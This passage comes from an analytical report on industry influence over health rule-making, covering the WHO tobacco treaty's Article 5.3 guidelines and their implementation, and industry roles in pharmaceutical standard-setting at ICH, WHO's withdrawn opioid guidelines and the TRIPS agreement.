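The guidelines set out four principles. The first is that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health policy. The second is that governments should be accountable and transparent in their dealings with the industry, and the third is that the industry should be accountable and transparent too. The fourth is that governments should not give tobacco companies incentives to set up or run their businesses, because their products are lethal.

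The parties then make eight recommendations to governments:

1. Inform officials and the public about the harm tobacco does and the industry's interference in policy.
2. Limit contact with the industry and make any contact transparent.
3. Reject partnerships with the industry and agreements that are not binding or enforceable.
4. Avoid conflicts of interest among officials.
5. Require the industry to provide accurate information.
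6. Stop treating the industry's "socially responsible" activities as normal, and regulate them where possible.
7. Give the industry no preferential treatment, such as tax exemptions.
8. Treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

Several of the detailed provisions affect who may help write a rule. Under recommendation 2.1, officials should deal with the industry only when, and only as far as, strictly necessary to regulate it effectively. A health ministry that wants to limit an additive in cigarettes may need to ask manufacturers how much they use, if possible at a public hearing or with a published record. Asking them privately what limit they would accept would be much harder to justify. However, the guidelines do not define "strictly necessary", so the decision is left to officials who may want the meeting.

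Under Recommendation 3.4, governments should not accept offers of help from the tobacco industry, or tobacco control laws or policies drafted by or with it. This rules out joint drafting even if an official writes the final version. A company could still criticise a published draft at a public hearing.

Under recommendation 3.3, governments should not accept or endorse a voluntary industry code offered as a substitute for enforceable law. For instance, if cigarette companies promised not to advertise near schools, a government should not drop its advertising bill in return. A code that went beyond existing law would not be a substitute, but governments should not endorse it either, because recommendation 3.1 covers any voluntary arrangement with the industry.

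Governments should also keep industry employees off any public body or advisory group that sets or implements tobacco control or public health policy (4.8), and out of their delegations to the COP (4.9). Both provisions also cover employees of organisations that further the industry's interests, such as trade associations. Under recommendation 4.9, parties should not use their free choice of advisers to benefit the industry, but the recommendation cannot take that choice away. The guidelines rely on disclosure for people who used to work for the industry, who should declare their earlier jobs when they apply for relevant public posts.

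State ownership creates a conflict of interest inside the government. According to a WHO map that Jacob cites, state-run monopolies accounted for 40 percent of the world's cigarette consumption. A finance ministry that depends on a state tobacco company's profits may weaken a health measure even without outside lobbying. Under Recommendation 8, governments should therefore separate tobacco control from the management of tobacco companies and keep representatives of state-owned companies out of COP delegations. Before the 2016 session, the treaty's secretariat proposed refusing credentials to delegates with ties to state monopolies. Several delegations objected that Article 5.3 does not mention exclusion, and the COP postponed the matter.

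### The argument for exclusion

The argument for exclusion starts with tobacco's death toll, which Burci puts at up to 7 million a year as of 2017. The toll shows how much harm a weakened rule could do, but it isn't enough to justify exclusion, since cars also kill many people and governments still consult carmakers about crash tests.

The second premise is that the conflict of interest is irreconcilable. The FCTC aims to keep reducing tobacco use, so the more a policy succeeds, the fewer cigarettes companies sell. A carmaker, by contrast, can build a safer car and sell just as many. An Ethiopian food and drug official told Ralston and colleagues that health policy aims for zero users while the industry wants to maximise its business.

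Smuggling is a limited exception, because governments and legal manufacturers both lose money to it. An Ethiopian customs official saw a mutual interest in stopping it. Jacob criticises the COP for twice refusing observer status to Interpol, the international police organisation, over its work with tobacco companies to track shipments. But governments and companies that both want to stop smuggling can still disagree about how to do it. In 2000, according to Tobacco Tactics, Philip Morris told US officials that working with the industry would reduce smuggling more effectively than the measures proposed for the treaty.

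Newer products could also weaken this premise. If heated tobacco replaced cigarettes and were far less harmful, the companies' sales would conflict less with public health. Some governments distrust this argument, and a WHO FCTC paper for the 2025 COP records a request to discuss "harm reduction" as a form of industry interference.

The third premise is the industry's record of deception. Officials can discount an argument from a known opponent, but this is much harder when it comes from an apparently independent scientist or farmers' group. The International Tobacco Growers' Association claimed to represent local farmers, but according to the 2000 report, tobacco companies funded it and directed its work. An exclusion rule therefore needs disclosure too, because WHO could not have excluded Vettorazzi as an industry consultant without knowing that he was one.

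Unlike the other premises, this one could stop being true if the companies changed their behaviour. ASH's *Trust Us* argued during the negotiations that the companies had not changed and should therefore have no part in shaping the treaty.

Finally, regulators must be able to do without the industry's help. The FCTC relies heavily on taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free public places and health warnings, which a government can design without a cigarette company's engineers. It needs more from the companies when it regulates ingredients or tracks packets through the supply chain. Burci notes that the treaty's protocol on illicit trade took almost four years to negotiate, partly because it was hard to design supply controls that did not involve cooperating with the industry.

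Recommendation 5 of the guidelines asks governments to require tobacco companies to report regularly on matters such as production, market share, marketing and lobbying, with penalties for false or misleading information. Regulators can then draft rules without the companies' help, even when they need the companies' data.

Excluding an industry is hardest to defend when one of these premises is false. If the industry's interests were compatible with the policy, governments would be turning away a useful ally. If governments needed the industry's engineers to write a workable rule, the rule might be worse without them.

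### Does a lawful business have a right to a hearing?

The tobacco industry's main objection is that a lawful business should have a say in the rules that govern it. Jacob develops this point, adding that tobacco rules also affect farmers, wholesalers and importers, who have rights of expression and participation under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He argues that nobody would exclude trade unions from the International Labour Organization because they have an economic interest in labour policy. He proposes that participants disclose their interests so that policymakers can take them into account.

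Some officials share the concern. An Ethiopian revenue and customs official told Ralston and colleagues that public servants have to listen to people who bring them complaints. Others, in the European Commission, feared that limits on contact with tobacco companies would set a precedent for other businesses, the "thin end of the wedge", according to *European Union implementation of Article 5.3*.

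Supporters of exclusion can accept that companies have a right to be heard but deny that they have a right to help write the law. Under the guidelines, companies can still speak at public hearings, and they can challenge a law in court, as BAT did in Kenya. The comparison with trade unions is also weak, because the tobacco treaty aims to reduce tobacco use, whereas the International Labour Organization does not aim to reduce the number of workers. Weishaar and colleagues found that companies used consultation to delay decisions as well as to put their case. These arguments are convincing, at least for keeping companies out of drafting and off advisory bodies.

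Some of the COP's own practices are harder to justify. In 2014 it refused observer status to the World Farmers' Organisation, partly because delegates feared that tobacco companies would use the organisation to gain entry. The history of the growers' association makes that fear understandable, but farmers fall outside the treaty's definition of the industry, and the parties have promised to promote other livelihoods for them. Checking who funded the organisation would have been a more precise safeguard.

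The COP has also closed meetings to the public to keep industry observers out. An Australian delegate pointed out in 2014 that this had shut out academics and students as well. A Ugandan delegate replied that some delegations had been unable to speak freely when tobacco companies were in the audience.

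## How far Article 5.3 has been applied and how tobacco companies got round it

Most governments have adopted only a small part of the guidelines on Article 5.3. In the most thorough count, *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the laws, codes of conduct and official reports of 155 parties with 24 of the guidelines' detailed recommendations. On average, the parties had acted on 16 percent of them, or about four each.

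In their reports to WHO, 104 of these parties said they had taken some action. Fooks and colleagues put the true figure at 128 (83 percent), partly because some governments did not realise that their existing laws were relevant. But 106 of those 128 (also 83 percent) had adopted fewer than eight of the 24 recommendations, and only eight parties had adopted more than half.

Most of the measures were older, general laws on matters such as gifts, party funding and officials' outside interests. Sixty-one parties had general rules on gifts to officials, while only three had rules aimed at gifts from tobacco companies. The general rules often had large gaps. In 27 of the 61 countries, they did not cover the head of state, and Georgia let officials accept gifts worth up to 5 percent of their annual income. The measures that governments wrote for Article 5.3 usually applied only to the health ministry.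 Twelve parties had formal rules against accepting the industry's help with tobacco policy, but only two explicitly extended them to other ministries.

Fooks and colleagues give several reasons why their figures may be too low. WHO's reporting form gives governments little guidance on what to include. The researchers emailed 104 governments, using machine translation, and received only 15 replies, so they probably missed unwritten practices. They lacked some data on conflict-of-interest rules and did not review freedom of information laws or systematically examine regional and local measures. But they gave a party full credit for a recommendation it had applied only in part, which pushes the figures up.

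By 2025, 102 countries had reported at least one measure to apply Article 5.3, according to Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*. The count a decade earlier was 104, although the two counts may not cover the same set of reports. A country that has issued a single circular to health officials also counts the same as Botswana, where, according to Sy (2025), in *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3*, the law requires officials to meet tobacco companies in public and publish the minutes, with fines and imprisonment for some violations.

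India has no national policy on Article 5.3, but 23 of its states and territories had adopted their own by 2025. Bhojani and colleagues studied 17 of them through a survey and group discussions with 258 officials and members of civil society. In nine states, few people outside the health department knew the policy existed. Most of the policies provided for an oversight committee, but only six or seven committees were active (the study's counts differ).

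The latest edition of a worldwide survey by campaign groups, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025), suggests that industry interference is getting worse. Of the 90 countries that the survey had scored before, 46 did worse than in the previous edition and 34 did better. Eighteen countries had adopted new measures or put existing ones into practice.

### Going around the health ministry

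Rules that bind only the health ministry encourage tobacco companies to lobby other ministries instead, a tactic known as venue shifting. Those ministries also make decisions that affect smoking. A trade ministry can challenge another country's tobacco law, a finance ministry sets tobacco taxes, and an agriculture ministry represents tobacco growers.

The Examination's *Top EU watchdog to investigate tobacco industry's undisclosed meetings with EU staff* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman began investigating undisclosed meetings between European Commission staff and the tobacco industry in August 2026. Industry representatives had asked the staff to intervene in other countries' policies, arguing that limits on tobacco sales were an unfair trade barrier. An earlier investigation by The Examination and Politico found that staff had taken actions that would have benefited Philip Morris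 International. Opening an inquiry does not establish a breach, but the case shows why a rule for health officials is not enough. A country that has excluded the industry completely may still receive its arguments in a letter from a foreign government.

Finance ministries often have their own reasons to talk to the industry. Norway's finance ministry, for example, used smuggling information from tobacco companies when setting taxes, despite doubts about its accuracy. In Latvia, a 2010 law barred the industry from the state committee on smoking, while someone with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked in the finance ministry's tax policy department. Fooks and colleagues cite both cases to illustrate the gap between health ministries and the rest of government.

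Tobacco companies can also influence policy through legislatures. Malaysia's health ministry wanted to ban anyone born from 2007 onwards from ever buying tobacco products, but parliament passed the 2023 law without that clause. According to Assunta, the deputy health minister admitted in parliament that the industry had successfully lobbied against it. His admission is unusually direct evidence that lobbying changed a law, although the government had also received legal advice that the clause might be unconstitutional.

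Companies used several of these routes before the COP met in Geneva in November 2025. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* describes how the Honduran foreign ministry invited BAT and Philip Morris International to a meeting to coordinate the country's position. In Brazil, an industry forum inside the agriculture ministry discussed the country's position that July. Brazilian industry groups then travelled to Geneva, where they could not enter the sessions but met their country's permanent representative to the UN several times.

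Access did not guarantee the result the industry wanted. Brazil went on to propose that parties do more to prevent nicotine addiction, including from newer products such as e-cigarettes. Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a rival text closer to the industry's arguments, and after many hours without consensus the parties postponed the matter to 2027. A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters also failed. In *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, Sassmannshausen (2025) quotes Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies calling the composition of the delegations "a bit out of control". Quan named no delegates in the article, and governments can disagree about e-cigarettes without prompting from companies. The parties did adopt decisions on the industry's legal liability and on future tobacco control measures. None of the 14 decisions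 listed in WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025) has Article 5.3 in its title.

### Foundations and front groups

In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president was Derek Yach, a former WHO official who had helped develop the FCTC. The foundation funded research and described itself as independent. Within weeks, WHO pointed to the conflict of interest and advised governments not to work with the foundation.

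Companies had secretly directed the tobacco growers' association, but the foundation's funder was publicly known, so it was not a front group in the strict sense of an organisation that hides its sponsor. Even so, a sponsor becomes harder to see as money passes from one organisation to another. The foundation now calls itself Global Action to End Smoking and, according to Tobacco Tactics, still operates on money from Philip Morris International. In 2024 it gave $127,308 to the owner of *Filter*, a magazine that later criticised the COP for excluding people who use nicotine.

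None of this shows that the articles were wrong, and some people who argue for e-cigarettes as a safer substitute have no industry funding. But excluding the industry works only if organisations disclose their links to it, and Fooks and colleagues found that few governments required them to.

### Investment arbitration

Many investment treaties let a foreign company claim compensation from a government before an international tribunal. The guidelines on Article 5.3 do not explicitly cover these treaties, and restricting who may advise a ministry does not prevent such claims.

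In 2010 Philip Morris companies brought a claim against Uruguay under its investment treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 percent of cigarette packets and limited each brand to one variety, so that smokers would not think a "light" version was safer. In July 2016 the tribunal dismissed the claims and ordered the companies to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs.

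Philip Morris Asia challenged Australia's plain packaging law in 2011, under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. It had bought the group's Australian business only after the government announced the law. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim, calling it an abuse of rights because the company had restructured to gain the treaty's protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. The tribunal did not decide whether plain packaging breached the treaty.

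Philip Morris lost both cases, but a claim can affect policy while it is pending. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's law to be decided before bringing in plain packaging, and parliament did not pass its own plain packaging law until 2016. A delay of several years in other countries may be worth more to a company than a lost case costs. A small country that cannot afford years of litigation might also give up a measure it could successfully defend.

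### Voluntary traceability schemes

Governments can fight cigarette smuggling by requiring a unique code on every packet and recording where the packet goes. Philip Morris International developed such a coding system, Codentify, and licensed it to its main competitors for free. The companies then promoted it to governments as a ready-made way to fight smuggling.

Whoever runs a cigarette tracking system controls the evidence of where cigarettes left the legal supply chain. Investigators have often found that smuggled cigarettes were genuine products of the large manufacturers. If a manufacturer generates the tracking codes and keeps the records, customs officers have to rely on that company for evidence that could incriminate it. A voluntary scheme can also weaken the case for a compulsory government scheme.

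The FCTC's protocol on illicit trade forbids its parties to delegate their tracking duties to the tobacco industry. Côte d'Ivoire repeated the ban in a 2022 decree, which Sy cites as an example of good practice. Manufacturers still have to print the tracking codes, since only they run the packing lines, but they do not have to generate the codes or hold the data. Assunta found that at least 20 governments still collaborated with the industry through agreements, training or anti-smuggling enforcement, and that 17 of them had not joined the protocol.

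### Who wrote the cigarette test

Under EU law, a cigarette may release at most 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Laboratories measure these emissions using a machine that smokes the cigarette. EU legislation has relied on ISO's methods since it first limited tar in 1990, and the current directive, from 2014, names the ISO standards that laboratories must use.

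Stella Bialous and Derek Yach traced the origin of these standards in *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), well before Yach took money from Philip Morris. Using internal industry documents, they found that much of the scientific work behind ISO's tobacco standards came from CORESTA, the industry research organisation that had secretly paid for the reviews of fungicides in the 1990s. CORESTA's members developed and compared test methods in their own laboratories. ISO's tobacco committee, which also included industry scientists, then turned many of CORESTA's recommendations into international standards. Few public health experts were involved. Bialous and Yach concluded that the standards were not an adequate guide for regulating tobacco and urged health groups to join the work.

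The test conditions matter as much as the limit. The ISO smoking machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. It leaves open the tiny holes that many manufacturers put in the filter, so air flows in and dilutes the smoke. Smokers often cover some of these holes with their lips and fingers, and those who get too little nicotine tend to take larger or more frequent puffs. A manufacturer can therefore add holes and get a much lower reading without reducing what smokers inhale by nearly as much.

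Canada's health ministry developed a stricter method that uses 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and blocks the holes in the filter so that no fresh air comes in. The machine draws 110 millilitres a minute, compared with 35 under the ISO method. When the Dutch public health institute tested 100 cigarettes this way in 2018, it measured levels at least twice as high as those the manufacturers had declared using the ISO method.

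The industry's influence over the drafting is well documented, but it is harder to show that its experts caused the weakness. The US Federal Trade Commission, a public regulator, adopted the same puff size and timing in 1967, so an ISO committee without industry members might have made the same choice. No machine can reproduce the way people smoke, and the Canadian method does not measure a typical smoker's intake either.

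The tobacco industry's expertise was not indispensable, though. In 2012 WHO's tobacco laboratory network, made up of government, university and independent laboratories, published its own procedure, based on more intense puffs than the ISO method uses. The ISO method's flaws were well known by then, yet the EU kept the method in 2014.

In 2018 Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, the Dutch foundation that had earlier sued its government over contacts with tobacco companies, challenged the ISO test. It and other organisations asked the Dutch authorities to remove filter cigarettes that exceeded the limits in normal use. The authorities refused because the cigarettes passed the test, and a Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

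In February 2022, the Court held that Article 5.3 of the FCTC does not prohibit all participation by the tobacco industry in making and applying rules on tobacco. The article is meant only to prevent the industry's interests from influencing tobacco policy, so the industry's mere participation in ISO's work did not make the EU provision invalid. The Court also noted that the guidelines are not binding. It declined to consider the newer studies of cigarette emissions because it had to judge the directive on what was known when the EU adopted it in 2014.

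The foundation had more success with its argument about publication. ISO sells its standards, and the EU had never published the ones at issue in its Official Journal. The Court held that a standard made compulsory by legislation cannot bind the general public unless it is published there, although it can bind companies that have access to the official text through a standards body. If the ISO method could not be enforced against the foundation, the authorities would have to use a method that was suited to measuring what a cigarette releases when used as intended and that provided a high level of health protection, especially for young people.

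The ruling leaves open what evidence would be enough under Article 5.3. A challenger would apparently have to show that the industry's interests had influenced the policy, not just that its experts sat on the committee. As in the fungicide case, such evidence may not exist. The question matters beyond tobacco because EU law also relies on committees with industry members for other standards, including those for AI.

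### Did Article 5.3 reduce influence or improve policy?

There is some evidence that Article 5.3 changes how officials behave. Participants in eight Indian states told Bhojani and colleagues about violations of their states' policies. Mostly, public bodies had taken money from tobacco companies or worked with them. A letter from the health or education authorities usually ended the arrangement. In Meghalaya, officials stopped a university from accepting tobacco money for research. Participants in two other states said that companies had reduced or stopped openly approaching senior health officials but now approached junior ones, sometimes through front groups.

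These are the impressions of people who run the policies or campaign for them, but they are specific and include failures. They suggest that a rule can end visible partnerships while some of the lobbying moves elsewhere. In *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022) report limited evidence that Article 5.3 measures work at national level. They see the article's main success as spreading the idea that the industry's interests conflict with public health, while the rules and tools for acting on that idea have lagged behind.

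The link with better policy is weaker still. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries' scores in the 2019 interference index with WHO's ratings of their tobacco policies, excluding taxes. The index runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more interference. A score 10 points higher was associated with a policy rating about 0.9 points lower, on a scale from 6 to 29, and a daily smoking rate 1.7 percentage points higher. Lee and colleagues say this confirms that the industry's activities increase smoking.

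Their data cannot show that. In another of their calculations, the link between the overall index and the policy rating was smaller and not statistically significant. They also found lower smoking rates among women where governments accepted more charity from tobacco companies. This probably doesn't mean that the charity stops women smoking, and the other correlations should be read with the same caution.

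The index itself is part of the problem. *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) describes the original version, designed for seven Southeast Asian countries. Campaigners score most of the 20 indicators according to their own perceptions, supported by evidence. One indicator records whether the government delays tobacco laws at the industry's request, so the index partly measures the policy that researchers compare it with.

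New Zealand's ranking fell from second in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of its ban on tobacco sales to future generations as one of the main reasons. The industry may have influenced that decision, but the new government also wanted the tobacco revenue to help pay for tax cuts. *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying* (Almeida, 2026) reports a later study that found some New Zealand politicians did not know about Article 5.3's requirements.

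Countries may also adopt strict tobacco laws and limits on lobbying for the same reason. A government that wants to reduce smoking is likely to favor both, and both are easier to adopt where the industry is weak. Brunei has the best score in the index, but it grows no tobacco, has no cigarette factories and is a small market. Its smoking rate fell only from 16.7 percent in 2000 to 16.2 percent in 2020.

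India may offer a better test because its states adopted their policies at different times. Researchers could, for example, compare how well states enforced advertising bans before and after adopting a policy, with states that had not yet adopted one as a control group. They would also need records of the industry's contacts with officials. Many participants in the Indian study said they could not judge their policy's effect because nobody was monitoring those contacts as they happened.

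## Companies as members of the rule-making body: pharmaceuticals

Drug regulators chose almost the opposite of the tobacco model. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes guidelines on how companies should test medicines and apply for approval to sell them, and the companies' trade associations are members. The drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990 together with one industry association from each region.

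The case for excluding companies is weaker for pharmaceuticals than for tobacco. Regulators and drug companies both want effective medicines to reach patients, and companies run most of the studies that the guidelines govern. But a company also gains from cheaper tests, and from tests that rarely find anything wrong with its product, so it has a conflict of interest in the matters ICH decides.

For ICH's first 25 years, regulators and industry associations decided the guidelines together, according to *Transnational pharmacogovernance* (2018). Each had two seats on the Steering Committee. IFPMA, the global industry federation, housed the secretariat in Geneva and at first paid for it. In 2012, after critics objected that industry representatives were chairing standard-setting committees, ICH reserved the chairs for regulators. RAPS's *ICH to minimize role of industry in harmonization* reports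 that the three founding regulators could now also start work on a topic without industry's support if all three agreed.

In October 2015 the members turned ICH into an association under Swiss law. The aims included separating the regulators' role in decisions more clearly from the industry's and making ICH less dependent on industry money, according to *ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), a presentation by the European Commission official who then chaired ICH's Assembly. By June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026).

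### From proposal to guideline

Once the members have chosen a topic, ICH writes a guideline in five steps (RAPS; LIMSWiki, *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*).

| Stage | What happens | Part played by industry members |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | The Management Committee recommends topics and the Assembly of all members decides | Sit on both bodies and help to seek consensus, but have no vote if it fails |
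| Step 1 | A working group of experts drafts a technical document | Appoint experts, who draft alongside the regulators' experts |
| Step 2 | The Assembly confirms that there is enough scientific consensus, and regulators then adopt a draft guideline | Take part in the first decision but not the second |
| Step 3 | Regulators invite comments in their own regions, and the working group revises the text | Their experts help to revise it, but only the regulators' experts sign it |
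| Step 4 | Regulators adopt the guideline | No vote |
| Step 5 | Regulators put it into practice | Encourage companies to comply |

Industry members therefore write much of the text but take no part when regulators sign and adopt it. They can still vote on some other Assembly business. Losing the final vote may have reduced their influence only a little, because the Assembly votes only when it cannot reach consensus, and by then their experts have usually worked on the draft for years. The European association, EFPIA, has experts in more than 30 ICH working groups. FDA staff procedures still describe the guidelines as the product of regulators and industry associations, "approved by each".

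The guidelines do not legally bind companies, and a company may justify a different approach. But ICH expects its regulatory members to implement the guidelines, so a company that departs from one takes a risk with its application.

In June 2026 the Assembly heard that a planned "roadmap" would include a revised way of choosing topics at the start of the process. Whoever chooses the topics decides which tests ICH will reconsider, so the revision could matter more to companies than a vote at the end.

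### Nine months instead of twelve

Before approving a drug for long-term use, regulators want studies of animals that have taken it for months. At ICH's first conference, in 1991, they agreed that studies in rodents should last six months. For other animals, such as dogs, some authorities expected six months and others twelve, so companies ran partly duplicate studies.

ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) reports that regulators from the three regions examined 16 cases in which they could compare six-month and twelve-month studies. In some cases the longer study found nothing new. In others the regulators could not agree on whether the studies were comparable. In a number of cases, harmful effects appeared by twelve months but not by six. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would or could have found these effects. They never agreed on how much the effects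 mattered for patients, but they settled on nine months.

The sociologist John Abraham and his colleague Tim Reed argue in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* that regulators and companies used the language of innovation to justify looser toxicity tests, and presented the change as a gain for patients.

The nine-month rule gives this argument only limited support. It shortened the longest studies, and the regulators knew that longer studies sometimes found more. But they reviewed the evidence themselves. EU law already accepted six-month studies, so nine months was no reduction there. FDA's *Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999) kept the option of twelve-month studies for some of the drugs that doctors knew least about, including the first drug of a new class.

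The FDA published the draft in November 1997 and gave the public two months to comment, but received no comments. Perhaps nobody objected, but one would also expect no comments when the benefit of a longer dog study is spread thinly over millions of future patients.

### The cancer test on mice

The evidence is stronger for cancer testing. Clinical trials are too short to reveal most cancers that a drug might cause, so regulators rely heavily on animal studies. By the late 1970s the authorities in North America, western Europe and Japan already required the same long-term studies in both rats and mice, typically for 18 to 24 months. Abraham and Ballinger (2012) point out in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* that this left little to harmonise.

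At ICH the industry and European regulators nevertheless proposed to drop the mouse study, arguing that mouse tumours were not relevant to human risk. The FDA refused, because substances that cause cancer in more than one species pose the greatest threat to people. In 1997 they compromised by allowing companies to replace the long mouse study with a six-month test on mice genetically engineered to develop tumours sooner. Nobody had yet shown that the new test could reliably identify carcinogens.

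Regulators then let the industry run the programme that was supposed to show it. Thirty companies provided the core funding for the $35 million programme, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. Of the 21 substances tested, six were known human carcinogens and 15 did not cause cancer in humans. That selection suits a company worried about false alarms better than a regulator worried about missed carcinogens. In 32 mouse tests of the six carcinogens, 17 results were correct, nine were wrong and six were unclear.

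The new test also used far fewer animals, at first 15 of each sex at each dose instead of 50. Suppose a drug gives tumours to one mouse in ten. A group of 50 will almost always include an affected mouse, but a group of 15 will include none about one time in five. Engineered mice should develop tumours faster, which could partly make up for the smaller groups.

By the mid-2000s, companies had sent the FDA results from the most popular version of the test for 17 drugs. It was negative for 16 of them, although most of those 16 had tested positive in rats. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency responded by recommending groups of 25 animals, which in the example would cut the chance of seeing no tumour to about 7 percent.

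Abraham and Ballinger, who drew on documents and 53 interviews, argue that the faults in the new tests were visible much earlier than regulators and companies tend to suggest. Regulators and companies usually describe this history as learning, in which they tried a promising method, found its faults and improved it. But after the validation programme ended, Britain's expert committee on carcinogenicity concluded that none of the new tests was a suitable replacement for the long mouse study, and the European and American regulators accepted them anyway.

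This is convincing about who controlled the validation but tells us less about harm. Companies still had to run the long rat study, and US government scientists found that tests on the engineered mice worked better when combined with one. Abraham and Reed (2003), in *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines*, conclude that ICH sped up drug development at the expense of safety standards, but this does not show that patients got cancer. Abraham and Ballinger do not identify a drug that harmed patients because the shorter test had missed a risk. Such harm could take decades to appear and would be very hard to trace, so the lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that no one was harmed.

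### What harmonisation achieved

ICH's defenders say that common rules spare companies duplicate tests and bring medicines to patients sooner. The first claim is true of the dog studies, where one study could replace two, and of ICH's common format for applications, which reduced duplication. *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa* says the industry's time and money played a critical role in ICH's early successes, including that format. Avoiding duplication does not explain the change in cancer testing, because the three regions already asked for the same studies.

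The evidence on speed is weaker. Abraham and Ballinger's interviewees estimated that the shorter mouse test saved about $750,000 per drug, and that an extra year of sales under patent could be worth a billion dollars for a very successful drug. But the rat study still took up to two years, and companies preferred to run the two tests side by side, so the shorter mouse test alone probably didn't bring many drugs to market a year earlier. Neither side's figures show how many patients benefited.

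Dropping an animal test also does not always reduce protection. In 2009 ICH dropped the requirement for a test in which animals received a single large dose and death was used as an endpoint. NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, had worked with AstraZeneca and 17 other companies to pool their data, which showed that the test had little scientific value. The companies wanted a cheaper rule, and the evidence supported the change. Regulators have their own reasons to want fewer animal tests. In October 2026 ICMRA (2026), an international coalition of medicines regulators, called for non-animal methods wherever possible and set a long-term goal of completely eliminating animals from toxicity and cancer studies.

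ICH later loosened the requirement for the long rat study too. Since 2022, companies have been able to use other evidence to argue that the study would add nothing useful. The main reason for the change was an analysis of 182 compounds from 13 companies, along with 76 known or probable human carcinogens. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, a 2024 report by the regulators involved, describes how ICH tested the idea between 2013 and 2020, before changing the guideline. This was much better than approving the mouse test first and validating it afterwards.

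If the benchmark is the regulators' legal duty to protect public health, there is moderate evidence of capture in cancer testing from 1997 to the mid-2000s. The industry proposed the weaker rule and controlled the validation, and regulators accepted results that independent experts found inadequate. But European regulators also favoured dropping the mouse study, and might have done so without pressure. The capture was also weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because drug testing still did far more good than harm. There is only slight evidence of capture for the nine-month studies.

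Regulators needed the companies' laboratories and data, but they did not need to give the companies seats on the steering committee. US government institutes had often helped validate the older tests. Regulators can also consult companies without making them members. A medicines working group in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, holds separate sessions with industry before the regulators meet, and lets industry representatives attend the regulators' meetings only as observers.

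### WHO's opioid guidelines

Companies can also influence a health body in which they have no seat, though this is harder to establish. In 2011 WHO published guidance on making controlled medicines such as morphine available to patients, and in 2012 it published guidelines on treating persisting pain in children. In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, alleged that Purdue Pharma, maker of the opioid OxyContin, had influenced both documents.

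Some of the prescribing directions in the WHO's opioid guidelines appeared to come from Purdue, according to the Washington Post's *Congressional report* (2019). Two legislators accused Purdue of working through its international arm, Mundipharma, which they said had paid influential doctors (Retraction Watch, *WHO formally retracts opioid guidelines that came under fire*, 2020). Purdue denied the allegations (WHYY, *UN health agency to remove controversial opioid guidelines*, 2019).

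WHO told the legislators in June 2019 that it would discontinue both documents, and had formally retracted them by January 2020. According to BioSpace's *WHO Removes Controversial Opioid Guidelines Following Scathing Congressional Report*, WHO cited new scientific evidence and added that the decision should also address concerns about its experts' conflicts of interest. Palliative care organisations objected and, in IDPC's *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019), called the claim of Purdue's influence false.

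Capture has not been proven here. WHO's withdrawal of the guidance was not an admission of capture, and financial ties between Purdue and people or groups who worked on the guidance do not show that the text would have been different without them. A doctor who had watched patients die in pain without morphine might have recommended wider access to opioids even if no company had encouraged it. Successive drafts, with a record of who proposed each change, would be better evidence. The alleged ties were still a good reason for WHO to have independent experts review the advice.

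### The companies behind TRIPS

Companies have achieved more in trade negotiations, without being parties to them, than the drug industry did as a member of ICH. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), in force since 1995, requires every member of the World Trade Organization to offer patents lasting at least 20 years from the date of application. This includes patents on medicines, which many developing countries had previously chosen not to grant.

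In *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), the political scientist Susan Sell traces much of the agreement to the Intellectual Property Committee, which twelve US companies, including Pfizer, Merck and IBM, formed in 1986 to get intellectual property into the coming round of trade talks. The committee then won over the main business federations of Europe and Japan, and in 1988 the three groups gave governments a detailed joint proposal. Sell reports that the committee's adviser, Jacques Gorlin, thought it had obtained 95 percent of what it wanted. Its main disappointment was the long transition period for developing countries.

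The evidence of what the industry did and intended is unusually clear. If this was capture, it was the kind Stigler had in mind, because the companies sought a rule that protected them from competitors. But Sell does not think they succeeded by their own efforts alone. The US government was worried about its trade deficit, already saw patents and copyrights as a national advantage, and threatened trade sanctions against countries that protected them poorly. Barring company staff from the talks would have made little difference, because American negotiators wanted much the same text.

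The TRIPS agreement probably suited the United States as an exporter of patented goods, and patents help to pay for research into new drugs. But the agreement threatened higher prices for patients in countries that had relied on cheap copies. In 2001 the WTO's members declared at Doha that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, which suggests that many of them thought the balance needed correcting. The evidence that companies shaped the text is strong, but the evidence of capture is moderate and depends on giving those patients' interests at least as much weight as the export earnings of the countries that proposed the rules.

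## Influence over scientific evidence and consensus votes: chemicals

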